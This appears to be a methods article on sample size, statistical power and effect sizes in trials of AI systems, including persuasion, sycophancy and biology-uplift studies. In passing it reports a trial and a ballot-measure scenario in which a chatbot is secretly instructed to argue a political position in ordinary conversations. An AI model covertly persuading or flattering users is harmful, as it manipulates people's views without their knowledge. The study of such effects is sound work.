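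An SD of 27 means that people hold nearly every position on the issue, since ratings spread evenly over the whole scale would have an SD of 29. Even with that much variation, a trial with 115 people per arm can detect a 10-point shift, roughly what a persuasive conversation about a policy achieves. Detecting a 2-point shift, about the size found in the American election experiment, takes 25 times as many people.

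### Rating people before the treatment

Most of the spread in the final ratings comes from differences of opinion participants already had when they signed up, not from the AI. If researchers also ask for a rating before the treatment, they can use it to predict each person's final rating and compare only the part it doesn't predict. When the two ratings have a correlation of $r$, the earlier one predicts a share $r^2$ of the variance in the later one, so the trial needs only $1 - r^2$ times as many people.

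At a correlation of 0.5, that saves a quarter of the participants. At 0.8 it saves 64%, so the 2-point trial in the table needs about 1,030 people per arm instead of 2,860. At 0.9 the trial needs about 540 per arm.

Some researchers subtract the first rating from the second instead. That multiplies the required sample size by $2(1-r)$, which is never smaller than $1-r^2$. When the correlation $r$ is below 0.5, the trial needs more participants than if it had ignored the first rating.

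The trial by Velez and colleagues shows how much adjusting for earlier answers can reduce the number of people needed. Their earlier test on social media compared two groups of people without this adjustment, and its standard error was 0.037 SD with 2,922 people. The main trial adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's views on basic income, as well as trust in the service and how much people used it. Its standard error was 0.018 SD with 2,566 people. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but halving the standard error just by recruiting more people would have taken about four times as many. A trial as precise for its size as the main trial would need about 5,700 respondents in total, instead of 27,000, to have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.034 SD. That is still more than twice as many as the main trial had.

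Adjustment works only with information collected before the treatment, because adjusting for something measured afterwards, such as how much people liked the chatbot, could remove part of the effect researchers are trying to measure. How far adjustment reduces the number of participants needed also depends on how well the earlier answer predicts the later one. A rating from ten minutes earlier predicts better than one from a year earlier, so a long follow-up needs more people than a survey right after the treatment. Some outcomes, such as signing a new petition, may have no earlier version to ask about.

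A possible drawback of asking first is that people may stick to their first answer to look consistent, or guess what the study is about. Velez and colleagues put their weekly question on basic income among questions about other policies, which probably made it stand out less.

### Several conditions for each person

Researchers can also put the same person in more than one condition. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to give a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then had no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot or a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Each participant experienced every condition at least three times, in random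 order.

The ordinary chatbot, although sycophantic, moved the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.216 SD closer together (standard error 0.035). That comparison used 10,091 decisions. By a rough calculation, a trial with one decision per person would have needed about 10,000 people for the same precision.

If each person gives one answer in each of two conditions, the trial needs $(1-r)/2$ times as many people as a trial with separate groups, where $r$ is the correlation between the same person's two answers. Part of the saving comes from collecting two answers from each person, which halves the number of people needed even if the answers are uncorrelated. The rest comes from comparing people with themselves, which cancels out lasting differences between them.

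All this assumes that a participant's experience in one condition doesn't affect their responses in the next. People can't unhear the case for basic income, so a persuasion trial of this kind has to use a different issue each time. Even then, a participant who has just met a fawning chatbot may find the next one harsh. Conlon and Schwardmann checked for such carry-over and found no significant difference between the first five decisions and the last five. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.2 SD or more, which is almost as large as the effect itself.

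A trial needs fewer participants if it gives everyone the AI and compares them with themselves beforehand, but the result is less useful because people who sign up for help with a habit may change it anyway. *Bloom* (2025), a study of a language model designed to help people change their behavior, had 54 participants. It could detect a change of 0.39 SD within people over time, but it could detect a difference between its two conditions only if that difference was at least 0.78 SD.

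### Better scales and larger control groups

A noisy outcome measure has a larger spread and so needs more participants. The *reliability* of a scale is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. In a trial with separate groups and no earlier rating, lowering reliability from 0.9 to 0.7 requires 29% more participants. Low reliability reduces power more when researchers compare people with themselves, because lasting differences between people cancel out, while the noise remains. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues cite an example of this kind in which the same drop in reliability cut power from over 99% to under 70%.

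Averaging several questions reduces noise, provided that the treatment affects all of them. In the five-question social media test by Velez and colleagues, answers to two questions about harm moved by 0.18 and 0.19 SD, while answers about whether social media helps people stay connected and whether to ban it for children under 16 each moved by about 0.05 SD. The average of all five moved by 0.17 SD, with the same standard error as the best single question, so the extra questions didn't improve precision here. But researchers can't know in advance which question will respond most, and picking it after seeing the results would be cheating.

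Turning a rating into a yes or no discards information. On the evenly split issue from the first section, ratings had an SD of 20 and a shift of 5 points raised support from 50% to 60%. A trial needs about 250 people per arm to detect that shift in the ratings and about 385 to detect it in the share of supporters. The extra people are worth recruiting if the outcome is, for example, a vote or a purchase, but there is little reason to convert a rating that researchers already have.

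A larger control group also helps, especially when several AI conditions can share it. The standard error depends on $1/n_{treated} + 1/n_{control}$, so adding people to either group reduces it. In the covert-persuasion trial, counting the overt group as controls before its conversation raised the number of controls from 898 to 1,412 and cut the standard error by about 11%. Recruiting a quarter more people for both groups would have cut it by the same amount. The overt and control groups could be combined because they had been randomly assigned and had used the same chatbot. Their views differed by only 0.009 SD, with a standard error of 0.024.

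If the treated and control groups start out equal in size, adding controls can reduce the standard error by at most 29%, because the chance error of the treated group remains. And if several AI conditions share a control group that happens to score low, they will all look better than they are.

With two arms and a fixed number of participants, an equal split gives the most power. When one arm costs more per participant, the best ratio of group sizes is the square root of the inverse ratio of costs, according to *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research center that runs trials of anti-poverty programs. If an hour with an expert debater makes a treated participant four times as expensive as a control, the control group should be twice as large as the treatment group.

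### People who never meet the treatment

If assignment to the AI condition raises the share of people who encounter the treatment by $c$, and the others are unaffected, the average effect is $c$ times the effect among those reached. The spread between people stays the same. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, the required sample grows by a factor of $1/c^2$.

In the covert-persuasion trial, $c$ was 51%, so the required sample is 3.8 times as large as it would be with full exposure. If everyone had heard the hidden arguments and responded as the exposed participants did, by about 0.068 SD, a simple trial would have needed about 3,400 people per arm. Because about half never heard them, the trial needs over 13,000 per arm. In the hospital trial in which 17% of patients used the chatbot they were offered, the required sample is 35 times as large.

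AI use in the control group also dilutes the effect, because $c$ is the difference in exposure between the groups. If 60% of the treatment group and 20% of the control group use an AI tutor, $c$ is 40% and the sample must be more than six times as large as it would be if $c$ were 100%. This problem will grow for trials of AI access, since it is hard to find people who don't already have it.

Researchers can try to expose more participants to the treatment. Velez and colleagues changed their service after five weeks, and they estimate that reaching the same share of people would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks. Researchers can also recruit people who are likely to encounter the treatment, based on their behavior before assignment, but then the result applies only to people like them.

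Researchers can easily overestimate exposure when planning a trial. Before their trial, Velez and colleagues replayed real opening messages from participants to see how often the chatbot would bring up basic income. It did so in 30% of test conversations when told to argue for the policy and 23% when told to argue against it. In the trial, it did so in 3.4%. Some of the gap may be because the replayed messages came from weeks when the researchers were setting participants tasks, including looking up economic data. J-PAL advises researchers to be, if anything, overly pessimistic about take-up.

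Dropout has a smaller effect on the number of participants needed. If 19% of participants don't answer the final survey, as in the covert-persuasion trial, the researchers need to start with 23% more. Recruiting more people restores the precision, but the comparison can still be biased if different kinds of people leave each group.

### More answers are not more people

A trial can look larger than it is when each participant gives several ratings. If 400 people each rate five statements about government spending, some of them after talking to an AI, the trial has 2,000 ratings. But someone who generally favors government spending will rate all five similarly, so the fifth rating adds less information than the first.

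Statisticians measure this overlap with the *intracluster correlation* (ICC), the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. Here each person is a cluster of answers. If each person gives $m$ answers in the same condition, the number of answers the trial needs grows by the *design effect*:

$$1 + (m - 1) \times ICC$$

With five answers and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the 2,000 ratings carry as much information as 667 independent ones. Treating all 2,000 as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of 1.7. An AI with no effect would then produce a significant result about 25% of the time instead of 5%.

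Researchers can correct for the overlap between a person's answers by averaging them or by using standard errors that allow for it, as Conlon and Schwardmann did. The overlap caused little harm in their experiment because each person's answers were spread across all the conditions. It causes the most harm when all of a person's answers fall on the same side of the comparison.

The same formula applies when researchers assign whole classes, teams or clinics to use an AI system. In J-PAL's example, 50 people per cluster and an ICC of only 0.07 roughly quadruple the required sample. Adding people to existing clusters helps much less than adding clusters, so we learn little from a trial that gives an AI tutor to two large schools and withholds it from two others, however many students they have.

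### How often researchers do the calculation

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that has long studied how people use software, rarely use power analysis. In *Small, Medium, Large?*, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) cite a count of experimental papers at CHI, the field's main conference, in which five of 519 used one. In their own earlier review of security research on software developers, they found five in 54. Twenty studies in that review gave enough information to check their power. All 20 had too little to detect a small effect by Cohen's standards (0.2 SD), and 11 had too little to detect even a large one (0.8 SD).

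*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 survey by Caine in which the median CHI user study had 20 participants and three quarters had no more than 46. According to the table in *How big a sample do I need?*, researchers who split 20 people into two groups have a 7% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD and a 56% chance of detecting an effect of 1 SD. Such a small sample can't support a claim that an AI has no effect on people's opinions, but it can be enough for the many user studies that aim to find out where people get stuck with a design or that have each person try every version.

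Studies in other fields are also often too small to detect small effects. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, cite a review in which the median study had 25 participants and fewer than 1% of studies had adequate power to detect a small effect.

When researchers do calculate the sample size they need, they often assume a "medium" effect because it is a standard option. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), which studied how people choose when talking to a chatbot, made this assumption and planned for at least 42 people per condition. For a choice between two options that would otherwise split evenly, the "medium" effect in that calculation corresponds to a gap of about 30 percentage points, such as 65% against 35%. That is larger than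 the 21-point shift that an openly persuasive conversation produced in the hypothetical vote on basic income. The study recruited well over a thousand people across all its conditions, but any comparison between two conditions with about 42 people each would miss most effects of the size that AI trials usually find.

J-PAL notes that Cohen's labels for effect sizes ("small," "medium" and "large") come from psychology experiments on undergraduates, and Giner-Sorolla and colleagues point out that Cohen warned against applying them rigidly.

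### Choosing the effect to plan for

A trial planned around the effects reported in earlier trials is likely to be too small, because published estimates tend to be too high. Suppose that the true effect of a chatbot is 0.2 SD and that many teams test it with 50 people per arm. The standard error is 0.2 SD, so only estimates of about 0.4 SD or more reach significance. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate in the right direction will be at least about twice the true effect. A team that plans for an effect of 0.4 SD will recruit about 100 people per arm, which gives it a 29% chance of detecting the true effect. It would need 390 per arm for an 80% chance.

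Naqvi and colleagues recommend treating published effects as upper bounds and, when there is only one study, planning for the lower end of its confidence interval. For the open conversation about basic income, that means planning for 0.31 SD instead of 0.36, which raises the number of participants per arm from about 120 to about 165. The advice can't be used for the hidden arguments, because the lower end of their interval is zero and no sample is large enough to detect an effect of zero.

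A small pilot study doesn't help researchers guess the size of the effect. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of 200 patients in which 94% of the treated group and 90% of the control group survive. The estimated effect is 4 percentage points, and its standard error is also 4 points. If the true effect is 1 point, a trial planned around 4 points would need to be 16 times as large to have the power its planners intended. Researchers also tend to follow up only the pilots that look promising, which pushes the estimates up. Pilots are more useful for measuring the spread of the outcome, the correlation between ratings and the share of people who drop out.

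It makes more sense to start from the decision the trial is meant to inform. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization, tells researchers to plan for the smallest effect that would matter for policy or justify the intervention's cost. A campaign choosing between a chatbot and an advertisement could work out how many votes the chatbot must win to pay for itself. Someone worried about close elections might care about a shift of 1 percentage point, and would then need 39,200 people per arm before any of the savings described above. Recruiting that many people may not be feasible, and it is better to know this before the trial starts.

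Gelman and colleagues suggest a way to check whether the hoped-for effect is realistic. Researchers first guess how large the effect is when the treatment works as intended. They then roughly halve that guess, because the treatment works less well on many people, and reduce it again to account for people it doesn't affect at all. If half are unaffected, the average effect is a quarter of the original guess. If 90% are unaffected, as Gelman and colleagues assume for marketing, it is a twentieth. An effect a twentieth the size takes 400 times as many participants to detect.

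The covert-persuasion trial fits the second version, dividing by 20, very well. In the separate survey experiment, an open conversation moved views by 0.56 or 0.82 SD, depending on the model. A twentieth of those effects is 0.03 to 0.04 SD, and the trial found 0.034. Some of this agreement must be luck, since 20 is a rule of thumb and far more than a tenth of the participants heard the arguments. A team choosing in advance between dividing by 4 and by 20 would have faced sample sizes that differed by a factor of 25. Still, dividing by either number would have predicted the effect of passing remarks better than using 0.56 or 0.82 directly.

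The budget often limits the sample size. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues describe a researcher who needs 787 people in total to detect an effect of 0.2 SD with 80% power but can afford only 500, which gives 61% power. The researcher can instead calculate the smallest effect that 500 people can detect with 80% power, which is 0.25 SD, and decide whether a trial that may miss smaller effects is worth running. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues consider this more honest than choosing a sample size by budget and then inventing an assumed effect to justify it.

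Researchers can avoid assuming an effect size by choosing the number of participants to reach a given precision. For a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance $E$ either side of the estimate, the number per arm is $2 \times 1.96^2 \times SD^2 / E^2$. To measure an effect to within 2 points on a scale with an SD of 27, a trial needs about 1,400 people per arm, whether the effect is 10 points or zero.

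## What does a null result or a very small effect show?

When a trial finds no significant effect, the AI may do almost nothing, or the trial may have had too few people to detect what it does. Researchers can tell which from the confidence interval. A narrow interval around zero means any average effect is small, while a wide one means the average effect could be close to zero or large.

A trial of 110 people, half of them with access to an AI system, has a standard error of 0.19 SD and a minimum detectable effect of 0.53 SD. Even if its estimate were exactly zero, the 95% interval would run from −0.37 to 0.37 SD, which includes the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation about basic income.

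Trials of this size are common in research on what AI helps people do. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run *human uplift studies*, trials that measure how much access to AI changes people's performance at a task. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. Paskov and colleagues found many of the experts through referrals, so these studies may not be typical of the field.

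A trial of 110 people can detect a difference of 27 percentage points if about half of people succeed at the task. That is enough for some questions, because some tools may help that much. But seven of the 16 studies assessed whether AI could help someone cause serious harm, and an AI developer that runs too small a trial of a danger gets a reassuring result. A drug company, by contrast, usually hurts its own case by running too small a trial, because it can't show that the drug works.

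### A laboratory trial with nine successes

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. The primary outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

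The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters, made no difference or more than doubled it. The one-sided P value was 0.76.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, rates at which about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Both pairs of figures imply that the AI would slightly more than double the success rate, and a ratio of that size is still inside the interval.

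The trial estimated the difference in percentage points much more precisely. A standard method for small proportions gives a range of about −10 to +7 points, which excludes the 15-point gain that the forecasters predicted. If 27% of people with AI could finish, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million. The trial therefore refuted the prediction that a quarter of novices with AI would succeed. It could not rule out that AI would double their chances, because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points, which is within that range.

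Hong and colleagues call their trial underpowered. They calculate that it had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. They based these figures on assumed effects, which is sounder than using the trial's own estimate, because power calculated that way only restates the P value. A trial would need about 320 people per group, four times as many as this one had, to have 80% power to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% in a two-sided test.

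#### Getting more out of the same data

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks in the trial. Such a model combines stated assumptions about what is plausible with the data, and in this one the results on each task also influenced the estimates for the others. The researchers estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% *credible interval* from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. Many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way. Under the model, the probability that AI helps is 85.5%.

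For the three core tasks together, the statistical model's estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the raw ratio was below 1. The estimate is higher because people with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. Using the data this way is reasonable, but the researchers chose the model after the trial, and the result depends on how similar the tasks are. Even in this more favorable analysis, the interval includes effects ranging from a moderate decrease in success to a doubling.

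Partial progress is also informative when few people finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who get ahead early tend to stay ahead. In a model of how far people got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

A null result and a statistically significant one can come from nearly the same estimate. In a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (P = 0.059). Among only the people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The AI group's success rate was 1.25 times the internet group's in the full analysis and 1.28 times in the restricted one. The significant result is less trustworthy because the restricted analysis leaves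 people out based on what they did after random assignment.

One of the trial's senior authors argues in a post for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026) that the null result was still very informative. It surprised most of the experts and forecasters, led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, and showed how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. These points hold for the absolute success rates, but they give less support to the idea that AI doesn't help novices. The author warns that such trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to ask what was going wrong. The models are also more than a year old.

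### Why small trials exaggerate

Statistically significant results from small trials tend to overestimate the effect, and some have the wrong sign. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) shows how to calculate both risks. A *Type S* error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign. A *Type M* error is an error of magnitude, which the paper measures by the *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

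Both depend on the true effect $D$ and the standard error $s$. If estimates follow a bell curve around the true effect, and $D$ is positive, then

$$P(\text{significant, right sign}) = \Phi(D/s - 1.96)$$
$$P(\text{significant, wrong sign}) = \Phi(-D/s - 1.96)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Power is the sum of the two probabilities, and the Type S error rate is the second divided by that sum. To find the exaggeration ratio, Gelman and Carlin simulate many estimates, keep the significant ones, average their sizes and divide by $D$.

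Suppose a team tests hidden arguments like those in the covert-persuasion trial on only 110 people, and the true effect is 0.034 SD. The effect is 0.18 standard errors, so the team has a 3.7% chance of a significant result in the right direction and a 1.6% chance of one in the wrong direction. A significant result therefore has a 30% chance of having the wrong sign. To be significant, the estimate must also be at least 0.37 SD in size, which is 11 times the true effect, and significant estimates will average 0.45 SD in size. An estimate that large could lead the team to report that a few passing remarks persuade people more than a whole conversation does.

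The table gives the same calculation for other true effects, always with 110 people.

| True effect (SD) | Power | Share of significant results with the wrong sign | Average size of a significant estimate (SD) | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034 | 5% | 30% | 0.45 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 8% | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 0.7% | 0.48 | 2.4 |
| 0.36 | 47% | Under 0.1% | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| 0.53 | 80% | Under 0.1% | 0.60 | 1.1 |

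When the true effect grows more than tenfold, from 0.034 to 0.36 SD, the average significant estimate rises only from 0.45 to 0.52 SD. So a significant estimate of half a standard deviation from a trial this small is almost no guide to the size of the true effect. Gelman and Carlin's rule of thumb is that exaggerated estimates become a problem when power falls below 50%, and estimates with the wrong sign become a problem when it falls below 10%.

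Even a study of thousands of people can be too small to measure a small effect reliably. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child (P = 0.015). But research has found that most influences on the sex ratio at birth change it by about a point or less. If the true difference were a full point, which Gelman and Carlin consider far too generous, a statistically significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be eight times too large on average.

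These calculations depend heavily on a guess at the true effect, so someone who dislikes a finding can make it look greatly exaggerated by assuming a tiny effect. Gelman and Carlin guard against this by taking the assumed effect from outside evidence and trying a range of values. The exaggeration ratio is an average over many imagined trials, so dividing one trial's estimate by it doesn't correct that estimate. There is no exaggeration on average if researchers publish and readers consider every result, significant or not.

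*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique in a psychology methods journal, accepts that these errors are useful for teaching but recommends other tools for designing and interpreting studies. One is to report the smallest estimate that could have been significant, which doesn't require guessing the true effect. For the trial of 110 people, that estimate is 0.37 SD. Another is to test against a minimum effect instead of zero. Andrew Gelman writes in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016) that he recommends Type S and Type M calculations to others but would not typically use them himself, because he doesn't want to summarize results by statistical significance.

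### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Researchers who want to show that an effect is negligible choose a *smallest effect of interest* before they see the data. Any effect smaller than this would make no difference to a decision. The researchers then use an *equivalence test* to check whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. The test consists of two one-sided tests, each usually with a 5% cut-off. At that cut-off, both tests succeed if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits set for the two directions.

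In the invented trial of 400 people from the first section, the standard error was 2 points on a 100-point scale. Suppose its estimate had been 1 point and the smallest effect of interest was 5 points. The 90% interval would extend 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −2.3 to 4.3. It would lie entirely between −5 and 5, so the researchers could conclude that any average effect is too small to matter.

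If the trial had only 80 people and the same estimate, the standard error would be 4.5 points and the interval would run from −6.4 to 8.4, so the result would be inconclusive. Both trials estimate a 1-point effect and neither is significant, so reporting only significance would make their findings look the same. The conclusion also depends on the smallest effect of interest. If that were 3 points, even the trial of 400 people would be inconclusive.

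Showing that an effect is small takes many people. For an 80% chance of passing the test when the true effect is zero, a simple trial needs about $17.1/\Delta^2$ people per arm, where $\Delta$ is the smallest effect of interest in SD units. That is about 430 per arm for 0.2 SD and 1,700 for 0.1 SD. With 110 people in total, the limits would have to be ±0.56 SD, which is larger than the effect of an open persuasive conversation. When only one direction matters, as in most trials of a danger, researchers need to test only that side and can use 12.4 instead of 17.1 in the formula.

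The hardest step is often choosing the limit. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much AI would have to help a novice for the effect to be meaningful. Their trial would pass a test with the limit set at 15 percentage points but fail one with the limit set at a doubling of the success rate. A rise from 1% to 2% in a rare but catastrophic kind of misuse might matter more than a 15-point improvement in something harmless.

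Statisticians also disagree about using the smallest effect of interest to plan a trial. Gelman and Carlin warn that an effect large enough to be important may be far larger than is plausible, so a trial planned around it will probably be too small to detect the true effect. Others usually reply that nobody needs to detect effects too small to matter. That is fair if the smallest effect of interest comes from a real decision and the researchers report a null result as "probably smaller than our smallest effect of interest" rather than "no effect".

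### Hidden arguments: significant and small

The covert-persuasion trial estimated an effect of 0.034 SD, with a standard error of 0.018. If the true effect is exactly 0.034 SD, the trial had about a 60% chance of a significant result in its registered one-sided test and would have had a 47% chance in an ordinary two-sided test. An identical second trial could therefore easily produce a non-significant result.

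The evidence that the effect is above zero is therefore fairly weak. The one-sided P value was 0.025, equivalent to 0.05 in a two-sided test. The seven weekly surveys also give little support for a positive effect. Velez and colleagues report estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, all below the final one, with standard errors of about 0.02. The effect may have appeared only at the end, after the researchers had changed the service to create more openings, or it may be smaller than 0.034.

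The evidence that the effect is small is much stronger. The 95% interval ends at 0.069 SD, so the data exclude average effects much above 0.07. The 90% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.064 SD, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a limit of 0.1 SD and fail one with a limit of 0.05. These limits are only illustrations, since anyone who picks a limit now already knows the result. Still, this is one of the few trials of AI users that can exclude an effect as small as 0.1 SD.

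The interval supports the conclusion that this instruction, on this issue, moved people less than a fifth as much as one open conversation did. This is more useful than the conclusion that hidden persuasion works, which a reader would draw from the result's significance alone.

### When do small effects matter?

Velez and colleagues call the effect modest but add that effects of this size "could matter in a close election." Psychologists have argued about this kind of claim for years.

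Funder and Ozer (2019) argue in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that a correlation of 0.05 indicates very little about any single event but may matter in the "not-very-long run", if researchers have estimated it reliably. In a trial with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of 0.1 SD. The effect of the hidden arguments is about a third of that, and the estimate is not very reliable.

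Götz and colleagues (2022) compare psychology to genetics, where many genes each have a tiny influence on behavior, and argue that small effects are the most likely to be real. In their view, a journal that accepts only large effects will mostly publish inflated ones. They add that small effects can have substantial consequences across many people and over time.

Primbs et al. (2022) reply that this argument, if accepted uncritically, could become a "blanket justification" for the importance of any small effect. Nearly any number looks impressive when multiplied by a whole population. Primbs et al. want researchers who call a small effect important to support the claim with evidence, or at least with reasoning that could be shown to be wrong. *Not all effects are indispensable* gives their worry some support. It reports that 31 of the first 48 works that cited Götz and colleagues did so to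 justify the importance of some effect, and that none considered arguments against its importance.

For AI persuasion, some of the reasoning is already open to checking, starting with repetition. If effects simply added up, a year of hidden arguments would do 12 times as much as a month. But effects also fade, and *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) makes the general point in its title. Suppose that each month adds an effect $e$ and that 40% of the accumulated effect survives into the next month, roughly what remained a month after conversations in the 2025 trials. The total then approaches

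$$e + 0.4e + 0.4^2e + \dots = \frac{e}{1 - 0.4} \approx 1.7e$$

Fading seems to slow after the first month, since about 15% of the effect remained after 5 to 10 months in the trials against expert persuaders. A year might therefore produce two or three times the effect of a month. Velez and colleagues saw no clear growth over eight weeks, so even that estimate may be too high.

The covert-persuasion service also has less reach than its number of users suggests. About 1.8% of its conversations were about economic problems, where basic income could come up naturally, while 0.3% were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. A company that wanted to change views on abortion would therefore have far fewer chances, unless it raised the subject itself and risked being noticed.

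In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million could persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people with AI and 10,000 without it. This advantage is real but much smaller than the low price of a chatbot conversation would suggest, and much of it cancels out if both sides buy the same tool.

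#### From one percentage point to an election

The effect of the hidden arguments on the hypothetical vote was 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Suppose ten million people vote on a ballot measure, 30% of them use a chatbot whose developer has secretly told it to argue for "yes", and half of these three million users already favor the measure. The chatbot can then win new votes only among the other 1.5 million. (In the trial, the chatbot argued against each person's own view, so nearly everyone could move toward its side.) A 1-point effect among those 1.5 million people would add 15,000 votes.

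Those votes raise the "yes" share by 0.15 percentage points, which changes the outcome only if "yes" would otherwise have received between 49.85% and 50%. If the "yes" share without them is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%, the chance of this is 0.15/20, or about 0.8%.

| Assumptions | Votes gained | Share of outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of voters use the chatbot, effect of 1 point | 15,000 | 0.8% |
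| The same, with the top of the trial's interval (3.7 points) | 56,000 | 2.8% |
| The same, with the bottom of the interval (−1.6 points) | −24,000 | 1.2%, all against the developer's side |
| Effect of 1 point, halved because fewer users hear the arguments | 7,500 | 0.4% |
| Also, the arguments stop a month before the vote and 40% of the effect remains | 3,000 | 0.15% |
| Also, a rival chatbot with half as many users argues for "no" equally well | 1,500 | 0.08% |
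| 60% of voters use the chatbot, effect of 3.7 points, no fading and no rival | 111,000 | 5.6% |

The positive results range from 1,500 to 111,000 votes, and the trial's interval also includes a loss. A chatbot could still change the outcome of a ballot measure decided by a few thousand votes, and a company that used chatbots this way in hundreds of elections would probably change some of the results. But the claim that a 1-point effect "could swing an election" depends mostly on assumptions about exposure, fading and competition. Velez and colleagues therefore want future evaluations to measure how often people encounter persuasive content in ordinary use, as well as how persuasive it is.

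## How can a trial tell one model or prompt from another?

A small trial can show that a chatbot persuades people, but a trial usually has to be much larger to show that one chatbot is more persuasive than another, because the difference between two persuasive chatbots is only a fraction of either one's effect.

In the tuition experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, even Grok 4, the weakest of the four models, had an effect of 18.8 percentage points. A simple trial with about 110 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. To have the same chance of detecting the 3.6-point gap between Grok 4 and the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4, a trial would need about 3,000 people per model. It would need about 17,000 per model to detect Claude's 1.5-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash, and nearly a million to detect GPT-4.1's 0.2-point lead over Grok 4, though it is hard to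 think of a decision that depends on so small a difference.

### Is Claude more persuasive than Grok?

Chen, Kalla and Le ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, run in August 2025, each of the four models talked with about 1,000 people about each issue. The placebo group, which mostly watched the unrelated video, had about 2,000 people per issue. On tuition, the standard errors were 1.4 points for Claude's effect and 1.3 for Grok's. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.4² + 1.3²), or 1.9 points. The gap of 3.6 points would then be about 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of significance.

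But the estimates are not independent, because both use the same placebo group. That group's chance error shifts both effects equally, so it cancels out of the gap:

$$(\text{Claude} - \text{placebo}) - (\text{Grok} - \text{placebo}) = \text{Claude} - \text{Grok}$$

The first calculation wrongly includes the placebo group's chance error, and counts it twice. If answers vary equally in every group, the placebo group contributes a third of the variance of each estimate. Without it, the standard error of the gap falls to 1.6 points, and the gap is 2.3 standard errors from zero. Placebo answers probably varied less than the others, since an unrelated video gives people little reason to change their minds, so the correct number of standard errors is between 1.9 and 2.3. Whether the gap is significant depends on where in that range the number falls, so researchers who want to rank models should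 publish direct comparisons between them.

Claude and Grok also had the highest and lowest scores of the four models, and chance tends to widen the gap between the extremes. With groups of this size, the first and last of four equally persuasive models would differ by about 2.3 points on average.

Repeating a comparison gives better evidence. Claude also led Grok on the minimum wage in August, by 3.2 points. In November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le recruited 6,157 people for a second experiment, which retested Grok 4 alongside three newer models. This time the chatbot always argued against the participant's view, which gave four combinations of issue and direction.

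| Chatbot's position | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For in-state tuition | 31.4 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 19.1 |
| Against in-state tuition | 7.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| For a $15 minimum wage | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 16.2 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 |

*Effects compared with an unrelated video, in percentage points.*

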